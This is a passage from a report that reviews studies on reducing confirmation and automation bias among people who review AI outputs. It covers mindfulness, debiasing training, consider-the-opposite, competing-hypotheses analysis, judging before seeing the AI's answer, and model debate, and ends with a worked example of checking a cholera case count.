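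Among the 226 people in the final analysis, the meditators were more willing to receive such information by about 0.25 standard deviations, roughly the difference between an average person and someone more willing than 60% of people. Ash and colleagues call the effect statistically significant, but its p-value was .060, or .084 after adjustment for characteristics such as age and education. Both are above the .05 cutoff that most researchers use.

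Avoiding bad news is also different from confirmation bias, because people do it to protect their feelings, whereas confirmation bias can occur without that motive. The two could overlap when someone's decision might have done harm. A clinician who has just approved an AI's drug dose may prefer not to hear how the patient reacted, and meditation might make that news easier to face. But a reviewer who simply assumes that the model is right has no particular reason to dread contrary evidence.

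The participants also reported what they would do in imaginary situations, and the purpose of the questions was fairly obvious. After two weeks of hearing that they should accept their thoughts and feelings, they may have thought that facing bad news was the right answer. A stronger test would offer them a real choice, such as whether to see how many of their decisions had been wrong.

The trial also does not support Paulus and colleagues' idea that mindfulness reduces bias by relieving stress. Both groups reported slightly less stress after the two weeks, but neither decrease was statistically significant. If meditation did make participants more open to bad news, it probably did so in some other way. Ash and colleagues suggest that the meditators reacted less strongly to unpleasant thoughts, and found some evidence of this in a questionnaire (p = .041).

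### Six weeks of meditation and critical thinking

In *A randomised active-controlled trial to examine the effects of an online mindfulness intervention*, Noone and Hogan (2018) tested whether regular meditation helps people reason better. They gave 91 students at an Irish university access to Headspace, a meditation app, and asked them to complete 30 ten-minute sessions over six weeks. Half got mindfulness training. The rest got a sham version, in which the same presenter told them to close their eyes and breathe but gave no guidance on how to direct their attention. Neither the students nor the researchers knew who had which version until the analysis was finished.

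The main test used everyday problems on topics such as medical research and social policy, with a maximum score of 194. The meditation group's average rose from 107.9 to 113.5, and the sham group's rose slightly more, from 107.8 to 113.8. Students may have improved because they had seen the test before, because they expected to improve, or because sitting quietly helped. Without the sham group, the researchers might have credited mindfulness with the whole gain.

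The meditation group also did no better on 16 questions about common biases (p = .74) or on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking (p = .27). A sample of this size could miss a small effect, but the results make a large one unlikely. On the main test, the 95% interval for the effect of real over sham meditation runs from 6.3 points worse to 3.2 points (about a fifth of a standard deviation) better.

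However, the students completed only half of the sessions on average, and about a third completed none. Their scores on a mindfulness questionnaire rose no more with the real training than with the sham. The students may never have become more mindful, or the sham sessions may have made people mindful too. The trial is therefore better evidence about giving people an app than about mindfulness itself, but it is still relevant to busy employers, who would probably do the same.

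### Two positive findings that did not replicate

People show the sunk-cost bias when they keep putting money into a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. This is closer to the situation in The Hague than most of the biases in these trials, because in both cases people stick to an earlier decision. In a 2014 study by Hafenbrack and colleagues, 78% of students resisted the bias after 15 minutes of meditation, compared with 44% after 15 minutes of letting their minds wander. Lueke and Gibson found that ten minutes of meditation reduced unconscious bias against older people.

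Williams and Polito (2022), in *Meditation in the Workplace*, tried to reproduce both findings. In their first experiment, 47 office workers in Sydney each heard a ten-minute guided meditation and a recording about the English countryside, at least a week apart. In the second, 119 students heard only one of the two. After each recording, participants decided whether to continue with a failing investment and took a test of how quickly they associated old and young faces with good and bad words.

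Meditation reduced neither bias. Among the office workers, 38% resisted the sunk-cost bias after meditating, compared with 43% after the other recording. Based on the published figures, the rough 95% range for meditation's effect runs from 26 points worse to 16 points better, which excludes the 34-point benefit in the 2014 study.

The difference may have come from the comparison groups. Letting the mind wander to past costs and future regrets could make people more prone to the sunk-cost bias, and the 2014 comparison group may have done badly for that reason. If so, the meditators did better only because mind-wandering made the other group's decisions worse. Williams and Polito also point out that their recording was five minutes shorter.

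Unlike Noone and Hogan, they found that meditation greatly increased scores on a measure of mindfulness. But the measure consisted of three questions about the recording, such as how much participants had focused on their breathing. People who had just heard instructions to focus on their breathing would naturally score higher, whether or not they were more alert to anything else. The increase therefore does little to strengthen the evidence that being mindful does not reduce these biases.

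### Emergency choices and split-second judgments

Crisis teams have little time, so a very short exercise would suit them best. In *The Effect of a 3-Minute Mindfulness Intervention*, Shortland, McGarry and colleagues (2021) tested one on 398 people recruited online in the United States. Half did a three-minute breathing exercise, and the rest listened to part of a Harry Potter audiobook. Everyone then faced five emergency scenarios based on decisions that soldiers and first responders had made. In each, they had to choose between acting and holding back, and both options had serious drawbacks.

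The researchers measured how long people took and how often they chose to act. They did not measure bias, and the scenarios had no correct answers, so the trial cannot show whether the exercise improved decisions. The speed result is also unclear, because the paper's abstract reports that decisions were faster after the exercise, but its discussion reports that they were not.

The paper also concludes that the exercise made people more willing to act, but they chose to act an average of 6.25 times out of 10 with the exercise and 6.24 times without it. The larger effect it reports comes from a statistical model that adjusted for how strongly people insist on finding the best possible option, measured with three questionnaires. That effect applies to someone who scores zero on all three, and nobody can score below ten on any of them. For a person with average scores, the same model implies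 almost no effect.

If the exercise had made people quicker to act, it would not necessarily have helped a team like those in The Hague, where the analysts needed someone to pause and merge the files. A reviewer with a long queue of AI outputs may also approve them too quickly already.

In another pair of experiments, meditation seemed to make bias worse. In *Effects of mindful breathing meditation on stereotype expression*, Vieth and von Stockhausen (2026) studied 96 people in Germany and then 69, few of whom took part in both experiments. Participants did several sessions of breathing meditation, muscle relaxation or podcast listening, totaling 45 minutes in the first experiment and 80 in the second. Before and after this training, they looked at pictures of men holding either a weapon or a harmless object, and had a fraction of a second to decide which it was, or whether to approach or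 avoid the man. People usually respond faster or more accurately when the picture fits a stereotype, for example when an armed man is Black rather than White.

The researchers expected meditation to help people ignore the man's ethnicity and focus on the object. Instead, stereotypes affected their decisions more after meditation in both experiments, while muscle relaxation reduced biased decisions. This suggests that becoming calmer and practising mindfulness can have different effects. If calm is what helps people under pressure, Paulus and colleagues' argument about stress may support relaxation more than mindfulness.

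A stereotype is a kind of prior belief, so these tasks have something in common with confirmation bias. However, they measure responses made in under a second, while reviewers usually have minutes and can use that time to correct a biased first reaction. The experiments were also small, with about 32 people per group in one and 23 in the other, so the increase needs replication before anyone concludes that meditation is harmful.

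### Revising decisions after AI advice

Other researchers have measured how mindful people already are and whether this is linked to how they think. When Thiedmann and colleagues combined their two trials, people who described themselves as more mindful, in the meditative sense, did slightly better on the bias tasks, but people who meditated more often did slightly worse. In the second trial, the link with mindfulness disappeared once the researchers accounted for how well people resisted tempting wrong answers on a reasoning test and how much they saw themselves as rational thinkers. Mindful people may therefore have done better because they tended to be reflective.

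Xavier, Hughes and Korunka (2026), in *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making*, applied this approach to AI advice. They surveyed 549 professionals in the UK, who first answered questions about mindfulness, including how often they did things without paying attention. Participants then studied sales figures for four products and decided how to allocate a marketing budget. After seeing a recommendation from ChatGPT, they could change their decision.

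Of the participants, 156 (28%) changed it. The researchers had predicted that more mindful people would do so more often, but found no such link (p = .826). The link did depend on creative self-efficacy, a person's confidence in their ability to come up with good ideas (p = .034). Mindfulness was associated with more revising among people with less of this confidence and less revising among those with more, but neither trend was statistically significant on its own. The researchers tested several combinations of traits, so one result at this level could be due to chance.

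Even a strong correlation would not have shown that mindful people are better reviewers. The study counted any change to the budget, including changes away from the AI's recommendation, and did not measure whether the new budget was better. If 28 out of 100 people had changed their budgets, the study would have recorded 28% whether they had all replaced a bad budget with a good one or had all dropped a good budget to copy bad advice, which would be automation bias.

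How much a person should revise depends on how their accuracy compares with the AI's. In the earlier example, a psychologist who was right 80% of the time had no reason to switch when an AI that was right 75% of the time disagreed. Someone who is right 60% of the time would disagree with the same AI in 45% of cases, and the AI would be right in two-thirds of those. Without further evidence, this person should switch whenever they disagree. Two people could therefore both review perfectly even if one revised 45% of their answers and the other revised none.

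This could also affect the result for creative self-efficacy. It would make sense for confident people to change their decisions less if they really were better at the task, but the same behaviour could be a sign of confirmation bias if they only thought they were. Xavier and colleagues recognise these limits and do not treat revising as an improvement. They recommend measuring how far people move towards the AI's advice, varying the AI's accuracy, and checking whether decisions get better.

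The study also did not train anyone to be mindful. If it had found that mindful people reviewed AI advice well, the reason might have been their education, patience or interest in the task, which a mindfulness course might not change.

### The test that is still missing

We know of no trial since 2022 that has taught mindful debiasing to crisis teams or to people who review AI outputs and then measured their confirmation bias, though a thorough search might find one. Each of the trials above lacks an essential part of this design. Muchow and Kleyman measured confirmation bias but reported almost nothing else. Xavier and colleagues studied responses to AI advice, but they did not train participants in mindfulness or check whether decisions were right.

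One version of the idea remains largely untested. The people in Maymin and Langer's study noticed new things about their surroundings and then answered unrelated questions. A reviewer could instead notice new things about the output itself, for example by writing down three ways this patient differs from the last one before deciding whether to approve the AI's treatment plan. That would be closer to what Langer means by sensitivity to context, and it might reduce bias even if looking around the room does not.

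An experiment could compare these reviewers with others who spend the same time summarising the plan. This comparison is necessary because any extra task makes people slow down and reread the output, which might help them find errors without making them more mindful. Both groups should review correct and incorrect outputs so that researchers can distinguish better judgment from general suspicion.

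Such a trial would have to be fairly large. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people who questioned a model reached the right answer in 38% of the cases where the model had been wrong. Detecting an improvement to 48% would take about 380 people in each group if each person reviewed one wrong answer. Fewer people would be enough if each reviewed several, but one person's answers tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number from different people.

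## Debiasing training for analysts

Debiasing training targets confirmation bias more directly than mindfulness does, by teaching people what the bias is and having them practise looking for evidence that could prove them wrong. Trials have measured confirmation bias itself, which most of the mindfulness trials did not, and people usually scored better after the training. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the training, and whether it carries over to real work.

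### A lecture and a racing case

In autumn 2022, Heerma van Voss and colleagues tried such training on people who assess national risks such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents. A European government, which the paper does not name, had chosen them to contribute to its national risk assessment. Seventy-one took part at the project's closing conference. They had almost 19 years of work experience on average but spent only about 27% of their working hours on risk analysis. The researchers compared them with 118 master's students on risk-related courses.

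Participants had 40 minutes to complete a first questionnaire. They then heard a 15-minute lecture on cognitive biases, took a break and worked together through a business case called Carter Racing. Afterwards they had 30 minutes to complete a second questionnaire with similar questions. Half of them received the two sets of questions in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets cannot explain an improvement.

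Carter Racing is a case modeled on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In the version that Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) describe in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, the head of a racing team must decide whether to race on a cold day or withdraw at a large cost. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed and looks inconclusive on its own. A second graph shows the races without a failure. Only someone who compares the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in such cold.

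The questionnaires combined Wason's card problems with questions about causes. In a typical cause question, a baker replaces three usual ingredients with margarine, honey and brown flour, and the cake turns out well. To test whether the honey was responsible, the baker should go back to sugar and keep the other two substitutes, rather than just look for another success by keeping the honey and changing the rest.

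Fifty-six analysts and 116 students completed both questionnaires. The analysts gave fewer biased answers than the students, and both groups improved after the session (F(1, 169) = 20.744, p < .001, partial eta squared 0.109). The change from before to after the session accounted for about 11% of the variation not explained by the other factors in the analysis. The researchers found no sign that students gained more than analysts on questions about national risks, though they had expected this because students had more room to improve.

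The researchers had also expected the analysts' advantage to disappear on general questions outside their field, but it did not. Experience may have made the analysts less biased, or the government may have picked people who already reasoned well. The analysts still showed clear confirmation bias, unlike the 21 crisis experts in the online survey. They averaged at least 0.35 on every test, on a scale from 0 to 1.

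### How much of the gain came from the training

Everyone in the experiment received the training, so nobody knows how much people would have improved just from taking a second test. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a review by Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), describes an experiment by Rhodes and others in which some participants watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later, these participants were less biased than they had been just after the video. Practice with the questions seems to have helped them, though less than training games helped others.

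Practice may matter less for confirmation bias than for other biases. Rhodes and others added up scores for several biases, so their result does not show which ones practice reduced. In three other studies in the review, people also answered repeated questionnaires and watched a training video, but showed no reduction in confirmation bias. This makes it more likely that the lecture and the racing case had some effect beyond that of practice, though a comparison with an untrained group would have settled the question.

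Two other results in the paper add little evidence for the training. The most biased participants improved most, but this would happen without training, because some people do badly on a first test through bad luck and are luckier on the second. The paper also gives much larger F-values (104.579 for general questions and 45.999 for risk questions) as evidence that scores fell. But that analysis controlled for each person's first score, so these values probably show that people who did badly on the first test also tended to do badly on the second.

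The questions are another weakness. The new risk scales had low reliability, and people's scores on the general and risk questions had a correlation of only 0.19. Someone who gave many biased answers about cakes and cards was barely more likely than others to give them about floods. Either the scales were too short to measure a person's bias well, or there is no single tendency toward bias for training to reduce. The participants also took the second test in the same session, while the lecture was fresh in their minds, and no one checked whether their later risk assessments improved.

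### People who think they are less biased than others

The questionnaires also measured the bias blind spot on a scale from −6 to 6, where 0 means people consider themselves as biased as the average person. Analysts and students both scored about 1, so they thought they were somewhat less biased than average. The training reduced the blind spot slightly (p = .018).

The size of people's blind spot was almost unrelated to their confirmation bias. The correlations were below 0.09 among analysts and 0.023 among students, and people whose blind spot shrank did not have a larger drop in confirmation bias. Unreliable questions can hide a real link, and 56 analysts are too few to rule out a moderate one, but the students' results make a strong link unlikely. An employer therefore cannot find the reviewers who most need training by asking them how biased they are, and feeling humbler after a course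 is not good evidence that it worked.

### A detective game and a video

Morewedge and colleagues had earlier compared two kinds of training, a computer game and a video. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, funded both to help intelligence analysts. In the game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that invite biased reasoning. After each level, experts explain the biases, and players learn how biased their own decisions were and try practice problems. The 30-minute video explains the same biases and suggests ways to avoid them, but includes no practice or feedback.

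The researchers randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to the game or the video, and 243 completed the laboratory session. The table gives the reduction in confirmation bias as the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes. A reduction of 0.35 means that about 64% of people improve if the changes follow a bell curve, compared with 50% if the average change is zero. The figure for the lecture and racing case is converted from the published F-value.

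| Training | Approximate length | Reduction on the same day | Reduction after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective game | 60 minutes | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Video | 30 minutes | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Lecture and racing case | 40 minutes | 0.35 | Not measured |

The lecture and case seem to have worked about as well as the video but much less well than the game. This comparison is rough because the studies used different questions, and less reliable questions make an effect look smaller.

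Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group either, so practice on the tests may have inflated all their figures. That practice cannot explain why the game did better than the video, since both groups took the same tests. The difference is good evidence that the game itself reduced biased answers, and it remained after eight weeks, although about a fifth of the participants had dropped out by then. The game took twice as long as the video, so the extra time may have helped, along with the feedback and practice the game provided.

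The video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise biases. Scores on a test of this knowledge rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 after the video and from 36 to 59 after the game. But people who watched the video gave more biased answers than people who played the game. Letting people make a biased judgement and then showing them their mistake is evidently more effective than teaching them to name the bias.

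### A hidden test in a business course

Puzzles given after a training session are a weak test of it, because people know what the session was about. A common objection to debiasing training, which Sellier and colleagues attribute to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is that it will fail in ordinary life because nothing there reminds people to watch for bias. They tested this on business students in Paris who had volunteered for the detective game. The students also had to solve the Carter Racing case in one of their courses, and nobody told them that the game and the case were connected. Some played the game before the case, and others were due to play it afterwards.

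Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had already played the training game (p = .022). That is 13 fewer wrong decisions per 100 students (95% confidence interval about 2 to 24). *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported a relative reduction of 29%, but these percentages work out to 19%, the figure now in the journal's online abstract.

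The researchers did not assign the students at random. Each student chose from the sessions still available, and more careful students may have signed up for earlier ones. The trained group scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though this could also be an effect of the game. The difference in how many students chose to race remained after adjusting for that test and for grades. It also remained among the 94 students who had signed up for sessions within three days of the case, of whom 48.0% of the trained and 72.7% of the untrained chose to race. These checks make selection a less likely explanation but do not rule it out.

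The effect may also fade. Among the 57 students who had played the game at least six weeks before the case, 63.2% chose to race. Sellier and colleagues report that this rate did not differ reliably from the rate among students who had played more recently. But judging from the percentages, it did not differ reliably from the rate among untrained students either (p is roughly .24).

It is also unclear what the trained students did differently. On average, they gave fewer reasons for racing than the untrained students (1.45 compared with 2.07), but not reliably more reasons against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, which the right decision depended on. Students may have thought of their written reasons after deciding. If the reasons do reflect how they decided, they suggest that training weakened the case for the tempting option without helping students find the evidence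 against it.

Training may simply have made the students more cautious, since withdrawing from the race was both the safe choice and the right one. Sellier and colleagues argue against this because the effect remained after they adjusted for students' confidence in their decisions, but a person can be confident in a cautious decision. A second case, with data that favoured racing, would have been a better check.

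### Reviews of the wider evidence

In a review, Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that had measured the effects of debiasing training at least two weeks later. Most tested games, which usually reduced bias more than videos did. In three of four studies, playing twice worked better than playing once. Only the study by Sellier and colleagues met the review's standard for transfer, which required better decisions in a realistic setting where people did not know anyone was measuring their bias.

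The reviewers suspect that people learn a "trick", such as checking the card that could break a rule, without changing their wider habit of favouring their own beliefs. Morewedge and colleagues partly answer this concern. They measured six forms of confirmation bias, and players improved even on the three that the game didn't teach, by 0.65 after eight weeks. But all six were measured with questionnaire tasks, so the result is better evidence that the trick is fairly general than that it would carry over to work.

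A larger review is less encouraging about confirmation bias. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. Training reduced biases by an average of 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups, a small effect. All the trials had an unclear or high risk of flaws that could distort their results. The researchers write in a post about the review, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, that confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge through education", although games did better than lectures.

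This conflicts with the gains among analysts and in Pittsburgh. One possible reason is that before-and-after gains include the effect of practice, which comparison with a control group removes. The type of training may also matter, since the detective game gave the immediate feedback that the post recommends and that many courses lack. Until someone repeats the hidden test with random assignment, a reduction of 13 wrong decisions per 100 is better treated as promising than as what an employer should expect.

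### Training people who review AI outputs

None of these studies trained people to review AI outputs. Everyone in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment saw a tutorial on exposing a model's mistakes, so its results cannot show whether the tutorial helped. The lesson from the card problems should be most useful to code reviewers, who could learn to try inputs that might break the code. It would be less useful to someone checking emissions figures without knowing the accounting rules.

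Training could also make some reviewers worse. It teaches people to doubt their first hypothesis, and the trained students in Paris were less confident in their decisions. A clinician with this training may give up a correct diagnosis when the AI suggests a wrong one, so training could reduce confirmation bias but increase automation bias.

If training mainly makes people more cautious, it may do more harm than good. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and training makes reviewers 13 percentage points less likely to approve any output, whether right or wrong. In every 100 outputs, they would catch about one more error and reject about 12 more correct answers. A trial should measure both effects, preferably some weeks after the course and without mentioning it.

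### Whether training would have helped in The Hague

The analysts in the crisis simulation already knew that their infection data were faulty, so a course on looking for contrary evidence would have taught them little about that problem. The trials also did not test work against a deadline. Heerma van Voss and colleagues allowed 70 minutes in total for questionnaires, and nobody had to choose between checking the data and finishing a map.

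The racing case nevertheless resembles the analysts' task, because people can find the right answer only by combining two sources. Trained students made better decisions on it but mentioned temperature no more often than untrained students, which makes it less likely that training would have led the analysts to merge their files. However, an analyst who habitually asked what would show that Lemau was not the worst-hit district might have seen the missing months as a threat to the group's main conclusion rather than just untidy data.

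Training seems more likely to have helped after the groups had placed their centres, because it addresses situations where people already have a belief to protect. It would also have taken none of their time during the emergency, since volunteers can take a course months beforehand.

Researchers could test whether a short deadline keeps the training from working by repeating the simulation with trained and untrained groups, giving some of each a short deadline and others a long one. If trained groups merged the files more often than untrained groups only under the long deadline, lack of time would be the main obstacle.

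## Review procedures that bring in contrary evidence

Training like that tested by Heerma van Voss and colleagues works only if reviewers remember, while working through a queue, to look for evidence against the AI's answer. An employer can instead build that search into the task, for example by hiding that answer until the reviewer has written down their own. These procedures take time on each case, and researchers have found clearer effects on how people search and reason than on whether they reach the right conclusion.

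### Considering the opposite

The simplest procedure is for reviewers to ask themselves, before settling on a judgment, how they would have treated the same evidence if it had pointed the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared this with a plain request to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment tested how people take in new evidence on social issues, and the other how they test an impression of someone's personality. In both, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the request for fairness, which gave people a goal but no method. According to the US National Academies, people are naturally good at finding reasons for an explanation they favour, but can produce contrary reasons if they have to.

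Later results are mixed. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported that experts who listed arguments against a suggested figure were less influenced by it. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high starting figure rated a supplier's costs at 5.75 on average if they considered the opposite and 6.21 if they did not. That difference passes the usual .05 cutoff only in a one-sided test, and the two groups' ratings of the supplier's service did not differ reliably.

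Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, tested a written procedure on Swedish judges. The judges read about a witness to an assault who had recently served a prison sentence for weapons offences. Some had to write down why the conviction would and would not affect the witness's credibility before giving their own view. Of the 96 professional judges who wrote reasons, 79% considered the conviction irrelevant, compared with 76% of the 143 who did not. Among 372 lay judges, the figures were 61% and 63%, a small difference in the opposite direction.

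Few of these judges seemed biased to begin with, so the technique had little to correct. The question also had no agreed right answer, so even a large change of opinion would not have proved that the judges had become more accurate.

*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways considering the opposite might work. People may split the difference between two possibilities, or they may become less certain and choose something in the middle. Either would lower confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose the exercise moves every reviewer halfway towards 50%, so that someone who was 80% sure of an AI answer ends up 65% sure. A reviewer who approves anything above 50% will still approve it, and one who needs 70% will send it back, whether it is right or wrong. To tell right answers from wrong ones, the reviewer has to learn something new,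 for example from a page they had not read.

### An outsider who looks for mistakes

A team can also assign someone else to raise objections. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) describe how the Dutch police came to use a devil's advocate after a murder in a Schiedam park in 2000. Police focused on a man who did not match the surviving child's description and could hardly have reached the park in time. A court convicted him, and the real killer confessed years later.

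Under the procedure that followed, an investigator from outside the team checks whether the evidence supports the team's theory, whether the team has pursued other lines of inquiry, and whether it had good reasons for rejecting other theories. Lenz and colleagues cite research suggesting that this can encourage reflection, but that the effects are subtle and depend on how open the team's leader is to criticism. An outsider can make sure that someone raises an objection, but the team can still go ahead anyway, as the decision-makers in the crisis simulation did.

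The main drawback is that it takes another experienced person's time. That may be reasonable for an AI-written treatment protocol that hundreds of patients will follow, but not for each entry in a long table.

Lenz and colleagues tested an alternative that takes fewer resources, in which investigators challenge their own conclusions. They gave 293 current and future German police officers a version of the Schiedam case. Some officers named the most likely suspect, while others described two ways the crime could have happened. All then learned that the suspect could have been in the park for only the last 7 minutes of the 19-minute period in which the crime took place. Half listed how this evidence supported their earlier analysis, and half listed how it contradicted it.

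The instructions did not affect how guilty the officers thought the suspect was, with average ratings between 42 and 45 out of 100 in all four groups. But officers who looked for contradictions proposed more next steps that would test an assumption, and those who reconstructed events proposed more steps that focused on evidence instead of a particular suspect. These improvements are uncertain because two people who coded the same steps often disagreed. The main effects also disappeared when the researchers counted only officers who had followed the instructions, although this sample was smaller.

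There may have been little bias to remove. In a pilot, people who had read only the first part of the case rated the suspect's guilt at 51 and an unknown person's guilt at 41. The study also ended before anyone could carry out the steps they had proposed. All the officers saw the same evidence, so a better search could not have turned up anything to change their minds.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

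Intelligence agencies have a more elaborate procedure, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed partly to counter confirmation bias. An analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst marks whether each piece is consistent with each explanation, gives less weight to evidence that fits them all, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. The analyst then checks whether the conclusion depends on a doubtful assumption and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

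Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, had half a day of training in it. All the analysts then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew 12 facts about him, such as his language, along with how common each was in each tribe and each tribe's share of the population. Under Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46%.

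Nine of the 25 analysts trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses (36%) chose the right tribe, compared with 8 of 24 untrained analysts (33%). Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. With so few people, the rough 95% range for the effect of the training runs from 24 percentage points worse to 29 points better, so the trial does not rule out a worthwhile benefit.

The analysts' written work shows more of what ACH changed. Twenty of the 25 trained analysts considered which facts could distinguish between the tribes, compared with 8 of the 25 untrained ones. But only 3 trained analysts considered the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 untrained ones. Nine trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, whereas all 16 untrained analysts whose work the researchers could check were consistent. Only 5 trained analysts followed ACH's central rule of counting only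 the evidence against each tribe.

Most untrained analysts already weighed evidence on both sides, so they may have had little bias to correct. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier study of 24 people by Lehner and others, in which analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias only among people with no experience of analysis.

Counting only contrary evidence would also cause problems in AI review, because it ignores how likely the answer was to be right beforehand. In the earlier example, an answer from a model that was right 95% of the time still had a 76% chance of being right after one contradiction. A reviewer using ACH would reject that answer if the alternative had no evidence against it.

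### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Forensic laboratories can control the order in which examiners see information, a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features. The examiner sees the suspect's print only after that, and records any change to the first description. This makes it harder to "find" a feature in a blurred mark just because the suspect's print has it.

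A reviewer of AI outputs can read the source and write down an answer and a level of confidence before looking at the AI's answer. But the reviewer then does much of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

In an experiment by Agudo and others (2024), from Helena Matute's group at the University of Deusto in Spain, people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases. They received advice from a supposed AI either before or after giving their own verdict. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when it came before their verdict.

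People who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can still defer to it afterwards. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and then made a final choice. After each case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. When a doctor and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, doctors switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Because every doctor judged first, the experiment cannot show how much that step helped.

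Writing down an answer also gives the reviewer something to defend. Even a preliminary decision seems to have had this effect on the students in Munich. Judging first could therefore reduce automation bias but make confirmation bias more likely. One safeguard is to treat the first answer as provisional and require the reviewer to check the source again whenever that answer differs from the AI's.

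A reviewer's first reading may also become less independent over time. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people who classified tissue images with help from a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the help stopped. In the new experiments, warning people about AI errors reduced this effect. However, people who worked with the AI after a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI help, so a warning is easy to give but does not replace working without the AI's answer.

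### Pauses and reasons to doubt the answer

A pause is an easier way to slow hasty approvals. In 2021, Buçinca and others tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least.

Srinivasan and Thomason used pauses more selectively. People answering science questions who had rated their trust in the AI above 8 out of 10 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing its next answer before responding. This reduced over-reliance and improved their final decisions. When trust was low, showing a message for 10 seconds that the AI was "thinking" before it answered did not help. The results suggest that people need the extra time while they can see the answer, but the two delays applied to people with different levels of trust,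 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the delay's timing.

The researchers also showed people with high trust one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. When the person and the AI had initially disagreed, over-reliance fell by 10–23% across three settings, and final accuracy rose by 8–20%. Showing reasons every time was less useful. With an overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse than if they had seen no reasons. The researchers suggest that people read the reasons less closely when they appear every time.

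Employers would find this selective approach harder to copy. Participants rated their trust after every question and learned whether the AI had been right, which reviewers at work often never find out. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from people's behaviour, but their estimates were not accurate enough.

### Debate between models

Carro and colleagues tested debates in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and respond to each other. Such debates rely on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. The main burden on the reviewer is reading several rounds of argument.

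Much of the benefit may come simply from seeing both sides. Recchia and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Arnesen and others that compared debate with several simpler methods. The strongest of these gave the judge a separate argument for each answer, with no exchange between them. On questions the model had got wrong, Recchia and colleagues' own participants also did better after reading arguments for both answers.

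The false beliefs in Carro and colleagues' experiments were probably weak. Rahman and others (2025) studied stronger ones by asking people to judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19. People were more accurate after hearing two AI advisers argue opposite sides than after hearing from one, although those sceptical of mainstream views gained less.

The sceptics could have gained less even if they treated the evidence fairly. Suppose a debate provides evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is true. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 80%, while someone who starts at 10% should move only to about 31% and would still reject the claim. The sceptic needs more evidence, or better reasons for the starting belief.

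Debate makes most sense when reviewers cannot check an answer themselves. If an AI has copied a number from a report, opening the report is quicker and more reliable than reading arguments about whether the number is correct.

### One figure, checked in two ways

Suppose a model reads a 12-page report from a district health office and records 412 confirmed cholera cases for March. The right figure is 299. A table on page 3 lists 412 suspected cases and 268 confirmed ones, and a note on page 9 adds 31 confirmed cases from two clinics that reported late.

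A reviewer who checks freely sees 412, opens the report and looks for that number. The reviewer finds it on page 3, in the row for March, and approves it. This repeats the mistake of Wason's students, because the reviewer would have found 412 there whether it was the number of confirmed cases or of something else.

Suppose the software hides the AI's figure and shows only the question. The reviewer reads the table and enters 268. The software then reveals 412, so the reviewer rechecks the column headings and easily sees that the model read the wrong column. But 268 is also wrong. If the model had read the right column, it would have made the same mistake as the reviewer, who would probably have taken the agreement as confirmation.

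Next, the reviewer must search the report for one fact that would make 268 wrong, and note where they looked. Searching for "March" and "late" leads to page 9 and the right total. The form should also accept "none found", because reviewers who must always report an objection may invent trivial ones.

| Possible error | Free check | Independent reading | Search for a contrary fact |
|---|---|---|---|
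| The model used the wrong column | Easily missed | Usually caught | May be caught |
| The model and reviewer both missed the late reports | Missed | Missed | Usually caught |
| A third clinic never reported | Missed | Missed | Missed without a list of clinics |
| The reviewer finds a problem but approves the figure anyway | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Preventing the last error requires a separate rule, such as that nobody can approve a figure until a named person has explained or corrected every discrepancy. This step was missing in The Hague.

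### Catching errors without rejecting right answers

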